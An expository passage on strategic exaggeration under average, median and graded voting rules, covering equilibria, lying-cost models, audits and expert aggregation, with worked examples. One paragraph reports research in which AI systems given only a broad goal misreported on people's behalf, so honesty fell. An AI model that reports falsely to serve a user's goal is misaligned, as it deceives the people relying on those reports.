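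Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, prove that if all the ideal divisions differ, at most one person's equilibrium proposal gives something to every project. At most one person can get exactly their ideal division. Since the total is fixed, everyone else sees at least one project get more than they want, and they give that project nothing. With two projects, this means giving everything to the other, but with three, a person can still split the money between the remaining two, so their proposal may be less extreme than in the one-dimensional game.

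The outcome may also no longer be unique. Rollmann, in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, gives an example with 100 euros and three people, here called Kim, Lars and Mona.

| | Ideal division | Proposal in one equilibrium | Proposal in another equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 30, 10, 60 | 10, 0, 90 | 90, 0, 10 |
| Lars | 10, 30, 60 | 0, 10, 90 | 0, 90, 10 |
| Mona | 20, 20, 60 | 50, 50, 0 | 0, 0, 100 |
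| Average | 20, 20, 60 | 20, 20, 60 | 30, 30, 40 |

In the first equilibrium, Mona gets her ideal division and Kim and Lars are each 20 euros away from theirs. In the second, all three are 40 euros away. Everyone would prefer the first outcome, which honest proposals would also have produced, but nobody can improve on the second by changing only their own proposal. If Kim moves 30 euros of her proposal from the first project to the third, the outcome becomes 20, 30 and 50. The third project's share is then 10 euros closer to her ideal, but the first's is 10 euros further from it, so she is still 40 euros away.

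But Kim's change would bring both Lars and Mona 20 euros closer to their ideals. If Lars made the corresponding change too, the group would reach the better outcome. In the one-dimensional game, no coalition can make a joint change that benefits all its members, but here Kim and Lars can. The bad equilibrium is also fragile, because even slight concern for the others would give Kim a reason to make the change.

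The problem remains in a larger group. With a thousand copies of each person, the same proposals would produce the same averages, and still nobody would be funding a project that had too much. Becker and colleagues leave open how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best available division. The problem also depends on what people want. If everyone wants projects only in fixed proportions, such as buses together with drivers, all equilibria produce the same division. Becker and colleagues credit this result to Brandt and others.

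When an election covers more than one issue, people may vote moderately even in a very large group. In De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2005), *Extreme Voting under Proportional Representation*, policy is a point in a square, with one issue on each axis and a party at each corner. If what a voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on the other, the earlier result still holds, and nearly everyone in a large electorate votes for a corner party. But the paper also gives an example where a fifth party stands at the centre and everyone votes for it, however many voters there are. A voter in this example might want policy to move directly left from the centre and strongly dislike any movement up or down. A vote for either corner party on the left would move policy diagonally, which is worse for that voter than leaving it at the centre. If the voter could name any point in the square, they would choose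 one on the left edge, so the moderation comes from the limited choice of parties.

The median is also not an easy replacement once there are three projects. If three people each split 100 euros equally between a different pair of projects, the median for every project is 50, and the group would have to spend 150. Puppe and Rollmann study a rule that scales the medians up or down to fit the budget, but this gives people a new reason to misreport. In one of their examples with five people, the medians of the honest reports are 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scales up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One person wants 20, 20 and 60. If she proposes 35, 35 and 30 instead, the third median falls to 30, and scaling 10, 10 and 30 up to 100 euros gives her exactly what she wants. Rollmann also describes a rule that fixes one project at a time at its median and gives whatever remains to the last. Under that rule,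 nobody gains by misreporting if their dissatisfaction is the sum of the gaps between what they want for each project and what it gets, but the result can depend on the order of the projects.

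## A small certain effect and a small chance of deciding

In the averaging game, every report changes the outcome, even if only by a millionth. In most elections, the option with the highest total wins, so a single ballot usually changes nothing but occasionally decides the result. "Tiny influence" can therefore mean a tiny effect that is certain or a large effect that is very unlikely. People have a reason to exaggerate in both cases.

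### The library and the pool

A town of 100,000 people has 10 million euros to spend on a library and a swimming pool. Everyone reports the share that the library should get, from 0 to 1, and the town adopts the average. Nora wants 0.6 and expects the average to be about 0.5. Whatever the others report, reporting 1 instead of 0.6 raises the average by 0.000004, which moves 40 euros from the pool to the library.

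Suppose instead that the town can't split the money. The library gets all of it if the average is above 0.5, and otherwise the pool does. Nora would rather have a library than a pool. Reporting 1 instead of 0.6 now changes the outcome only if the other reports add up to between 49,999 and 49,999.4. In that range, the library wins only if she exaggerates. If she has no idea what the others want and thinks their total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99,999, the chance of this is about 1 in 250,000. With 10 million euros at stake, her exaggeration moves about 40 euros on average, as much as before.

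The chance of deciding depends heavily on how close Nora expects the vote to be.

| What Nora believes about the other reports | Chance that reporting 1 instead of 0.6 decides the vote | Money moved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Their total could equally well be anything from 0 to 99,999 | 1 in 250,000 | €40 |
| They are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1 | about 1 in 570 | about €17,500 |
| They are independent and average 0.52 | less than 1 in a trillion trillion | practically nothing |

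In the second row, the total will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 50,000, so a near-tie is fairly likely. In the third row, the total will be around 52,000, and with 100,000 independent reports it will hardly ever differ from that by enough to produce a tie.

Nora has no reason to report 0.6 in any of these cases. She can't overshoot, as she could under the average, because the library cannot win by too much. But if she expects a clear result, her incentive to exaggerate is so weak that even a slight dislike of lying would outweigh it.

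### Why finer grades may add nothing

When there are three or more options, a voter also has to decide how to grade the ones in the middle. Suppose the town adds a car park to the list and asks people to grade each project from 0 to 10, and the project with the highest total wins. On a scale from 0 to 100, Nora's satisfaction would be 100 with the library, 60 with the pool and 0 with the car park, so her honest grades are 10, 6 and 0.

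In a large election she should give the library 10 and the car park 0. The pool is harder, because a point for the pool can help it beat the car park, which would raise her satisfaction by 60, or help it beat the library, which would lower her satisfaction by 40. Say that each extra point has a 1 in 60,000 chance of saving her from the car park and a 1 in 20,000 chance of costing her the library. On average, a point for the pool then changes her satisfaction by

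60/60,000 − 40/20,000 = −0.001.

Her honest six points would leave her 0.006 worse off, so she should give the pool 0. If the two chances were swapped, each point would leave her about 0.0023 better off, and she should give the pool 10. Each point has the same effect as the last, so she should give either all ten or none. A grade of 6 is a best response only if the two effects cancel exactly, and then any other grade would do just as well.

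Nuñez and Laslier (2013) prove a general theorem about this in *Preference Intensity Representation*. It covers *additive* voting rules, under which voters give points to the options and the highest total wins. They call a ballot *extremal* if it doesn't amount to abstaining and isn't a mixture of other available ballots. Nora's honest ballot of 10, 6, 0 isn't extremal, because it is a mixture of 60% of the ballot 10, 10, 0 and 40% of the ballot 10, 0, 0. A ballot of 10, 10, 10 isn't extremal either, because it favours none of the projects and so amounts to abstaining. The extremal ballots are the six that give some projects 10 and the others 0.

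The theorem is that two additive rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections, meaning they have the same equilibria. Grading from 0 to 10 is therefore equivalent to approval voting, in which people tick every project they find acceptable. Grading from 0 to 100 is too, so the finer scale adds nothing if voters are strategic. If voters had ten points to divide among the projects, the extremal ballots would put all ten on one project, and the rule would be equivalent to giving each person a single vote.

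Nuñez and Laslier also prove the converse for rules that award points by rank, that rules with different extremal ballots are not equivalent. With three candidates, the Borda count gives 2 points to a voter's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. All six possible rankings are extremal ballots, whereas voting for a single candidate allows only three, so strategic voters can behave differently under the two rules.

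The theorem is about what strategic voters would do. Field trials of graded voting can test how many real voters use the middle grades.

### Why small committees are different

The argument for all-or-nothing scores assumes that each point is equally likely to be decisive. This is nearly true in a large election, because the gap between two totals could take any of thousands of values, and a gap of three points is about as likely as a gap of eight. In a small committee, some gaps can be much more likely than others.

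Suppose Nora and three colleagues choose between the same projects. She gives the library 10 and the car park 0, and she thinks her colleagues' totals are equally likely to be those in either row of this table.

| Others' total for the library | For the pool | For the car park | Winner if Nora gives the pool 0 | Winner if she gives it 6 | Winner if she gives it 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 24 | Car park | Pool | Pool |
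| 18 | 20 | 10 | Library | Library | Pool |

Her average satisfaction is 50 if she gives the pool 0, 60 if she gives it 10, and 80 if she gives it her honest grade of 6. A 6 is enough for the pool to beat the car park but not enough for it to beat the library. No ballot of only 0s and 10s gets her more than 60.

*Overstating*, an earlier working paper by Nuñez and Laslier, also concludes that voters in small electorates need not overstate. Even in these electorates, a wider choice of grades does not greatly change which options can win.

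### A theorem in favour of the average

Nora can gain by exaggerating when the decision is an average, but in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004) single out the average as the rule that best limits such gains. They call a rule *threshold strategy-proof* if nobody can gain more than a given small amount by misreporting once the group is large enough. They assume that people's satisfaction is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that a shift in the outcome changes anyone's satisfaction by at most a fixed multiple of the shift's size.

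Suppose the multiple is 100, so that moving the outcome from one end of the scale to the other changes satisfaction by at most 100 points. One of n people can move the average by at most 1/n of the scale, so nobody can gain more than 100/n points, which is 0.01 points in a group of 10,000.

Peters and colleagues prove that a rule that treats all participants alike is threshold strategy-proof exactly when each person's influence shrinks to zero as the group grows. The all-or-nothing vote on the library and the pool doesn't meet this condition, because a single report can move all 10 million euros if the vote is close enough, however large the town is.

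The median fails too, even though it is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked, because Peters and colleagues allow other preferences. Suppose Omar most wants the town to spend nothing on the library (0), but much prefers a complete library (1) to a half-built one (0.5). Of his neighbours, 50,000 report 0.5 and 50,000 report 1. If Omar reports 0, the median is 0.5, the outcome he likes least. If he reports 1, the median is 1. He would gain just as much in a similarly divided town of a million.

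The average limits each person's influence by spreading it evenly. If everyone in a group of n reports 0 and then people switch to 1 one at a time, any rule that gives a unanimous group what it wants must move the outcome from 0 to 1. At least one switch must therefore move it by 1/n or more. Under the average, every switch moves it by exactly 1/n. Peters and colleagues set a lower bound on how large a group must be to achieve threshold strategy-proofness. They prove that with at least five participants, the average is the only rule that meets this bound, treats everyone alike and respects unanimity.

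### The size and the sign of the gain

This theorem is compatible with the finding that nearly everyone exaggerates under the average. The theorem limits how much a person can gain by exaggerating, while the equilibrium depends only on whether they gain at all. The table shows both for someone who wants 0.6 when the others average 0.5.

| Number of equal participants | How much closer to 0.6 the outcome is if they report 1 instead of 0.6 | Best report |
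|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000004 | 1 |

The gain is 0.4/n, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows but is always positive. The average rule is therefore *approximately strategy-proof*, meaning nobody can gain more than some small amount by misreporting. In its exact equilibrium, nearly everyone still reports 0 or 1.

In the earlier example where F(y) = √y, exaggeration raised the outcome from 0.333 to 0.382. In a group of a million, no single person can move the average by more than a millionth, but everyone's exaggerations together move it by 0.049. A larger group reduces each person's gain but does not eliminate the strategic bias.

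Approximate strategy-proofness is also a weak reason to expect honesty. Whatever people report, nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by changing their own report. Honest reports are therefore almost an equilibrium, but so is any other set of reports, including random numbers. If a gain of 0.0000004 is too small to make someone start exaggerating, it's also too small to make someone stop.

### Carroll's measure

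Gabriel Carroll (2013) argues that most voters will be sincere if they expect to gain too little from misreporting. As Núñez and Pivato explain in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, he measures a rule's *susceptibility to manipulation* by the most that a voter could expect to gain by misreporting. Carroll calculates how this amount changes for several common rules as the electorate grows. In his model, each voter treats the other votes as independent draws from the same distribution.

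We can use the measure to compare the two ways of spending Nora's 10 million euros. If the town were a hundred times larger, her gain under the average would be a hundredth as large. But in an all-or-nothing vote that she expects to be finely balanced, her chance of deciding would fall only to about a tenth of what it was, because the typical gap between the totals grows with the square root of the number of voters. Someone who thinks that voters ignore gains below a certain size could use these figures to predict when voters will be honest. But the measure can't be used to find that size, or to tell whether voters ignore small gains at all.

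Uncertainty about other voters can reduce the gain, but in general it can't remove it. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) builds on a theorem by Andrew McLennan about voters who hold the kind of beliefs that Carroll assumes. It applies to rules for choosing among three or more candidates that treat voters alike and never elect a candidate if everyone prefers a particular rival. If such a rule never gives any voter a reason to misreport, whatever distribution they have in mind, it must be a *random dictatorship*, which picks a voter at random and elects that voter's first choice.

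Allowing very small gains doesn't help much. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), Carroll showed that for rules without a random element, a similar impossibility holds even if voters can gain a little, as long as the gains shrink faster than 1/n^1.5, where n is the number of voters. For a million voters, 1/n^1.5 is one billionth.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) proposes a test designed for markets. The test applies to a participant who treats the others' reports as independent draws from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance. A rule passes if, for every such distribution, honesty is approximately the best choice in a large enough market.

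Azevedo and Budish illustrate the test with two ways of auctioning government bonds. In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays what they bid. Someone who values a bond at 100 and expects bids above 95 to win should bid 96, which saves 4 however many other bidders there are, so this auction fails the test. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same market-clearing price. One bidder among thousands can hardly affect that price, so the gain from bidding dishonestly vanishes and the auction passes. In the studies they review, bidders in pay-as-bid auctions bid well below what the bonds were worth to them, but bidders in uniform-price auctions hardly did so, even when there were only 13 of them.

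Azevedo and Budish point out that the test is not useful for voting, because every rule that treats voters alike passes it. One voter has almost no effect on the outcome of a large vote, so they can't gain much by lying. Even an absurd rule would pass, such as setting the library's share to 1 minus the average report. People who wanted a larger library would then have to ask for a smaller one, but each would gain very little by doing so.

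Bidders in an auction have a reason to be honest that voters lack. A bidder can hardly affect the price, but their bid still determines whether they get a bond at that price. Someone who values a bond at 100 and bids only 50 will miss out if the price is 95. In a vote, everyone gets the same outcome, so a voter who barely affects it loses almost nothing by reporting nonsense. Azevedo and Budish therefore define a stricter test, which voting rules fail. It requires that honesty also be clearly better than at least one other report, for some beliefs about the other participants, however large the market is.

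Azevedo and Budish also argue markets that pass the original test are fair to unsophisticated people, who lose very little by being honest. Under the average, one person loses very little by being honest, but a large group can lose much more. Suppose half of Nora's town wants to give the library 0.4 of the money and the other half wants 0.6. If the first half is honest and everyone else reports 1, the average is 0.7. By reporting 0 instead, any one of the honest people could have lowered the average by only 0.000004, but all of them together could have lowered it by 0.2.

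### Random checks

Núñez and Pivato propose to encourage honesty by occasionally ignoring the totals. With a small probability q, the organisers draw one voter and two options at random, and choose whichever of the two that voter's ballot ranks higher. A voter who misreported their preferences may then get the option they like less. Núñez and Pivato compare this to random tax audits, which can reduce evasion even if they are rare.

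Each of the n voters has only a q/n chance of being the one the organisers draw. A small q can therefore outweigh the benefit of misreporting only if the chance of a near-tie shrinks faster than 1/n as the electorate grows. Núñez and Pivato call this condition *regularity*. It holds if voters expect a lead that grows in proportion to the electorate, as Nora did when she expected the other reports to average 0.52, but it doesn't hold for her other two beliefs.

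This kind of check is much less effective under the average, where Nora's report always affects the outcome. Suppose the town draws one resident with probability q and adopts that person's report, and otherwise adopts the average. If Nora reports 1 instead of 0.6, the average moves 0.4/n closer to what she wants. But if the town holds a draw, she has a 1/n chance of being chosen, which would leave the outcome 0.4 away from what she wants. Her gain and her expected loss are both proportional to 1/n, so the check doesn't become more effective as the town grows. If her dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance between the outcome and 0.6, honesty is her best choice only if q is at least 1/2.

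## What happens when exaggeration carries a small cost

Nora moves 40 euros from the pool to the library by reporting 1 instead of 0.6. Suppose each percentage point of the budget that moves towards the split she wants is worth 1 euro to her. Her 40 euros are 0.0004 of a percentage point, so exaggerating is worth 0.04 cents to her. If she minds writing down a false number even slightly, she may prefer to report 0.6.

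### The best report with a lying cost

Let g be what it is worth to a participant to move the outcome towards their ideal point by the full length of the scale. For Nora that is 100 euros. Raising her report from b to s moves the outcome by w(s − b), which is worth gw(s − b) to her. Suppose that her lying cost is (c/2)(s − b)², so that a small untruth costs very little and one twice as large costs four times as much. Exaggerating then leaves her better off by

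gw(s − b) − (c/2)(s − b)².

Each further unit of exaggeration brings in gw and costs c(s − b). She should stop where the two are equal, which gives

s − b = gw/c.

If exaggerating would take a person who wants a higher outcome past the top of the scale, she reports the top. A person who wants a lower outcome exaggerates by the same amount in the other direction.

In the table, c is 1 euro, so reporting 1 instead of 0.6 causes Nora discomfort equivalent to losing 8 cents. The table also assumes that the others average 0.5 and that g stays at 100 euros whatever the size of the group.

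| Number of equal participants | Value to Nora of reporting 1 instead of 0.6 | Best report if c is zero | Best report if c is €1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €4 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | €0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | €0.04 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | €0.0004 | 1 | 0.601 |
| 1,000,000 | €0.00004 | 1 | 0.6001 |

In a group of a million, where her weight is one millionth, a cost c of 8 cents removes nearly all of her exaggeration, while with no cost she exaggerates as much as the scale allows. She reports 1 as long as c is at most 0.025 cents. Above that, her report falls smoothly, to 0.7 when c is 0.1 cents and 0.61 when c is 1 cent. The range of costs at which she reports 1 shrinks in proportion to her weight, so as the group grows without limit, any fixed cost above zero eventually makes her almost honest.

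Renault and Trannoy's results for large populations therefore depend heavily on their assumption that voting is free. Their argument holds only if the cost of lying is small compared with gw, and gw is very small in large populations.

The lying cost also keeps small exaggerations from adding up to a large change in the average. Without the cost, reports that each moved the average by less than a millionth could together move it by 0.049. If nobody exaggerates by more than gw/c, the average can't move by more than gw/c, which is 0.0001 in the last row of the table.

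The squared cost is only one possibility. If lying costs a fixed amount however big the lie, people either tell the exact truth or go to the end of the scale, and in Nora's town a fixed cost of a tenth of a cent is enough for the truth. A large group becomes honest under either assumption, provided that everyone has some lying cost. Suppose instead that a quarter of the people have none and the rest are honest, and that scruples have nothing to do with tastes. The outcome then solves

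y = ¼(1 − F(y)) + ¾μ,

where μ is the true mean. In the example with F(y) = √y, the outcome is 0.352, compared with 0.333 if everyone is honest and 0.382 if nobody is. A quarter of the group produces more than a third of the bias. If the unscrupulous people are mostly on one side, they can do more damage than that.

### Stakes that grow with the group

Nora's 100 euros covers only what the library is worth to her, but she may also care about her neighbours. Suppose she thinks each of them would gain as much as she would, and she values a euro gained by a neighbour at a tenth of a cent. The neighbours then add about 10,000 euros to g in a town of 100,000, and about 100,000 euros in a town of a million. Her weight falls as fast as g rises, so gw stays at about 10 cents and she reports 0.7 in both towns. If she valued a neighbour's euro at half a cent, she would report 1 in a town of any size.

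Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan applied this reasoning to why people vote at all, in a 2007 article on voting to improve the well-being of others. The argument requires very little altruism, but Nora must believe that her preferred outcome is better for other people. That is plausible for flood defences or vaccines, but much less so for the office thermostat, where Carla knows that a warmer room would please David and Ella and annoy Anna and Ben. If she cares about all four equally, most of the effects cancel out, and she has little more reason to exaggerate than if she cared only about herself. People who care a lot about strangers may also be unusually reluctant to lie, in which case c rises with g.

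The number of people a decision affects can differ from the number who report. If a thousand raters shape an AI model that a hundred million people use, a rater who cares about the users has a weight of 1/1,000 but stakes proportional to a hundred million. Even a substantial lying cost might not keep such a rater from exaggerating.

### Exaggerating for its own sake

Some people enjoy exaggerating. A diner who gives a restaurant one star out of five after a slow meal may be venting, with no thought of what the rating does to the average. If each unit of exaggeration brings a pleasure worth e, whatever it does to the outcome, the best response becomes

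s − b = (gw + e)/c.

As the weight shrinks, this approaches e/c instead of zero. With e at 20 cents and c at 1 euro, Nora would report about 0.8 whether her town had 100,000 people or 100 million.

Political scientists call a vote *expressive* if the voter casts it for the satisfaction of supporting something. The economist Julio Rotemberg models voting with two such motives, that people care more about those who agree with them and that they feel better when they learn that others share their opinions. Voting can therefore be a way to make like-minded people feel better.

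Expressive and strategic exaggeration can look identical, but only strategic exaggeration changes with news about the other reports. Iris, the trustee who wanted 0.45, should report 0.3 if her colleagues are honest and 1 if they exaggerate. Someone who reports 1 to show support for medical research will do so either way.

The satisfaction could also come from doing the right thing. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, argue that a large electorate is more likely than a small one to choose the option that voters consider morally better. When a vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome, the expected material loss from voting against one's own interest is close to zero, so ethical satisfaction counts for more. Their experiments were consistent with this. In an averaging game, a large group could likewise give more weight to non-material motives, but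 this could either reduce or increase exaggeration, because some people would feel virtuous for being honest and others for backing a good cause as strongly as possible.

Jean-Robert Tyran's experiment in *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* gives reason to doubt that people vote expressively because the expected cost is low. Participants voted on a proposal to tax everyone in the group and donate the money. If a low expected cost led them to vote morally, those who didn't expect to affect the result should have been more willing to vote yes. Expressive voting was common, but the low expected cost didn't explain who did it. People's expectations about the vote seemed to change how much they got out of expressing support, rather than what it cost them. Treating e as constant is therefore probably too simple.

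### The effort of working out which way to push

An exaggerator also has to know which direction helps. If Nora would rather give up a cent than work that out, she should not bother for a gain of 0.04 cents. In a small group the gain may be worth the effort, but people can still fail to find the right answer. Puppe and Rollmann had groups of five divide a budget among three projects. Under the average rule, when the best strategy was easy to see, participants mostly made the extreme proposals that theory predicts. They did so less often when it was hard to see. Under the median rule that scales the result to fit the budget, some participants could have got exactly what they wanted by misreporting, but the right misreport was difficult to work out and none of them found it.

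But honesty sometimes takes more effort than exaggeration. Nora has to think about her preferences to settle on 0.6 rather than 0.5 or 0.7. Writing 1 is less work, because she only needs to know that she wants more for the library than the town is likely to give it.

### Do people mind lying?

The best evidence on lying costs comes from experiments in which participants roll a die in private, report the number and are paid in proportion to it. The experimenters can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know what a large group of honest people would report. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average payoff of an honest group and 1 is the payoff when everyone claims the maximum, the average was 0.234. People therefore gave up about three-quarters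 of what they could have gained by lying.

That is strong evidence against the premise that misreporting carries no cost, but it doesn't fit the formula gw/c well, because the formula makes exaggeration proportional to the stakes. In these studies the most that a participant could gain ranged from cents to 50 dollars, and an extra dollar changed the average on the 0-to-1 scale by no more than about 0.005. Dishonesty increased little as the stakes rose, and it persisted when they were only cents. Perhaps some people will lie for almost nothing and others won't lie even for 50 dollars. If so, a large averaging game would look like the mixed group above, with a minority at the ends of the scale. This is an extrapolation, because the stakes in these studies were never as low as 0.04 cents.

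The size of the lies is also evidence against a squared cost. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel found in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* that the most common lie was to claim the maximum, although some participants claimed less. A squared cost would lead people to exaggerate a little, whereas a fixed cost would lead anyone who lies to claim the maximum.

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments, with more than 1,600 participants, to find out why people hold back from lying. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the outcome that paid more. When the chance of drawing it rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have drawn the better outcome is less suspicious when that outcome is common. A dislike of lying can't explain the rise by itself, because the lie is the same in both cases. Participants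 also lied less when the experimenters could see the true draw. The researchers conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. A simple model reproduces the data by assuming that people have a fixed dislike of lying and a separate dislike of being suspected, which grows with the probability that they lied.

The second cost may be close to zero in a large anonymous vote. Even if the reports are public, a report of 1 looks sincere when many people really do want 1. Exaggeration should therefore be more tempting in a polarized group than in one where nearly everyone is moderate.

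Exaggeration also seems to depend on whether a person or a machine receives the report. In the experiments in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), participants tossed a coin ten times at home and earned 2 Swiss francs for each success they reported. Those who reported to a person by voice call claimed about 54% successes, which implies that they cheated on 7.6% of the opportunities. Those who used an online form claimed about 62%, which implies a cheating rate of 23.4%. Participants claimed 60% successes when reporting to an automated telephone system that played recordings of the experimenter's voice, and 56% in text chat with a real person. When a second set of participants could choose how to report, those who had reported suspiciously many successes in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form.

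Software can apparently restrain people who feel it is watching them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less beside a robot or digital avatar that showed awareness of the situation than when they were alone. But according to a Neuroscience News report on research from the Max Planck Institute, honesty fell to between 12% and 16% when participants had an AI system do the reporting and gave it only a broad goal. A voter who tells an AI assistant to get the library as much money as possible never has to write down a false number, and the assistant can also work out whether to report a number that is too high or too low.

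All this evidence concerns facts such as the roll of a die. Abeler and colleagues excluded situations where people's reports affect one another's best choices. Nora's 0.6 is a preference, and if she sees the number on her ballot as an opening bid, as she may, asking for 1 wouldn't feel like lying. How much of the aversion to lying carries over to averaging games depends on whether participants see their number as a report or a bid.

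### Honest only when it costs nothing

Economists who design voting rules often assume a much weaker form of honesty. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call a person *partially honest* if they lie whenever it gets them a better outcome, however small the gain, and otherwise tell the truth.

Even a slight preference for honesty can have large effects under some rules. Dutta and Sen imagine a planner who wants to choose the right outcome for a group but doesn't know its members' preferences, although the members know one another's. Each member announces the whole group's preferences, an outcome that would suit them, and a whole number. If all or all but one agree on the preferences and outcome, the planner adopts that outcome. Otherwise, whoever named the highest number gets to choose. Ordinarily, everyone could agree on the same false announcement,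 and nobody could gain by departing from it. But a partially honest member, who prefers to tell the truth when lying brings no benefit, would switch to the truth, because one dissenting announcement doesn't change the outcome. Dutta and Sen prove that with three or more people, one partially honest member is enough for the planner to reach any goal that meets a mild condition, even without knowing who that member is. The condition is that an outcome counts as acceptable if all but one of the members like it best.

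Under the ordinary median, a person never gets a worse outcome by being honest than by lying, so a partially honest person always reports truthfully. If all five office colleagues are partially honest, it is no longer an equilibrium for them all to write 12 degrees.

Partial honesty has almost no effect when the decision is an average. Dutta and Sen explain that their scheme works because it is "less responsive" to individual announcements, whereas an average responds to every one. If the rater among a million who wants a score of 0.6 reports 0.6 instead of 1, the average ends up 0.0000004 further from her ideal. Partial honesty only breaks ties, so she still reports 1, exactly as if c were zero. She would be nearly honest only if she weighed the lying cost against the outcome.

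Puppe and Rollmann found little sign of partial honesty in their experiment. Under the scaled median, many participants could have told the truth without getting a worse result, but they often chose another proposal that served them equally well. Participants may have been comfortable misreporting their ideal division of the budget because the experimenters had assigned it to them.

### Lotteries and audits

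If people's own reluctance to lie is too weak to stop them exaggerating, the organisers can try to add a deterrent. Núñez and Pivato do this with a random check that occasionally lets one voter's ballot decide between two options. The organisers don't need to know voters' true preferences for this to work.

Núñez and Pivato's proof shows how often the check has to happen. Let m be the number of options, γ the smallest difference in satisfaction between any two of them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ the chance that a voter gives to a near-tie. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of options, and a lie about the ranking reverses at least one. Honesty is the best choice if

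(q/n) × γ × 2/(m(m − 1)) ≥ (1 − q)τ.

The left side is the least a liar can expect to lose in the check, and the right side is the most they can expect to gain in the ordinary vote. When the town chose between a library, a pool and a car park, Nora's satisfaction was 1, 0.6 and 0 on this scale, so γ is 0.4. If she thinks the chance of a near-tie among 100,000 voters is one in a billion, a check with a probability of about 1 in 1,300 is enough to keep her honest. But if she thinks it is one in a thousand, the town would have to settle the matter by lottery more than 99.8% of the time.

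Núñez and Pivato suggest setting q to √(nτ), which is 1% in the first case. This leaves a margin for people who see less difference between the options than Nora does. If nτ shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, q does too, and the lottery hardly ever overrides the vote.

Under a continuous average, every vote is a near-tie in their sense, so τ is 1 and a rare lottery is not enough. Nora needed one at least half the time when her dissatisfaction was proportional to distance. With squared distances, no lottery short of certainty makes her fully honest. Her best response satisfies

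s − b = (b − y)(1 − q)/q,

where y is the average. The size of the group has dropped out. If the average is 0.5, she reports 1 when q is 20% or less, and still reports 0.7 when q is 50%.

Rounding the average can make the method work, because Núñez and Pivato's theorem covers averages as long as there are finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose the town rounds the library's share to the nearest tenth, and Nora is confident that honest reports would average about 0.48. Her report matters only if the average is almost exactly 0.45 or 0.55, which she can practically rule out, so a rare lottery is enough to deter her from exaggerating. If she has no idea where the average will fall, rounding doesn't help, because she then has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of changing the result by a tenth, which is worth as much to her on average as a certain change of 0.000004.

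An audit with a fine can deter exaggeration much more strongly than the lottery. Suppose the town checked each report with a probability of 1%, however many people voted, and fined exaggerators 100 euros. The expected fine would be 1 euro, which is 2,500 times what Nora stands to gain, and the ratio would be higher in a larger town. Even auditing just one report in the whole town would deter her if the fine were more than 40 euros. The lottery is weaker because its only penalty is a bad outcome. For Nora, a library share of 1 instead of 0.6 is a loss of 40 euros, and the organisers can't increase that loss.

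Tax inspectors can compare a declared income with bank records, but the town has no record of how much Nora really wants to spend on the library. Audits are therefore possible only where a report has a right answer, as with the test questions that some companies mix into their paid raters' tasks.

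## How much information survives exaggeration

Groups often ask for reports because each participant knows something the others don't. Nobody else can then check a report, even when there is a right answer, so exaggeration can hide facts that everyone would want the decision to reflect.

### Three directors and a ferry

*Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) models a group of experts who each know one relevant fact and have a bias that everyone knows about. One of its examples is a company board deciding how much to invest in a project.

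Suppose the project is a new ferry. Petra studies demand, Quinn studies costs and Rosa studies safety. Each arrives at a score between 0 and 1. All scores are equally likely, and one director's score gives no clue to another's. Each director then reports a score, and the company invests the average of the three reports, on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't adjust the reports, even if it suspects exaggeration. Rausser and colleagues assume this because many organisations that publish averages, such as review sites, have to follow fixed rules.

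All three directors want the investment to reflect the average of the true scores. But Petra likes ferries and wants 0.06 more than that average, Rosa wants 0.06 less, and Quinn wants exactly the average. Each director's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the investment and what they want, and there is no penalty for lying.

Petra's report has a weight of one third, so she has to add 0.18 to her score to raise the average by 0.06. She also expects Rosa to report too little, so she adds enough to cancel that out. Rausser and colleagues call the second part *counter-exaggeration*. In a group of n experts, someone with bias k adds

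nk + the total amount that they expect the others to take off.

If the scale had no ends, the exaggeration would never stop growing. Petra would add 0.18, Rosa would take off 0.36 to offset that and pull the average down, Petra would add 0.54, and so on. Rausser and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists unless the scale has a limit on at least one side.

With limits at 0 and 1, the process stops when Petra adds 0.6 and Rosa takes off 0.6. Rosa can't report less than 0, so her reports fall by only 0.42 on average. Petra therefore needs to add 0.18 for her own bias and 0.42 to offset Rosa's reduction, for a total of 0.6.

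| Director | Bias | Report if the true score is 0.2 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 0.06 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Quinn | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rosa | −0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Petra reports 1 whenever her score is above 0.4, and Rosa reports 0 whenever hers is below 0.6. Rausser and colleagues prove that if all the biases differ, at most one expert can avoid ever reporting a limit. Anyone who did so would get exactly the expected outcome they wanted, and only one person can get that, as with the trustees.

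### What the average still reveals

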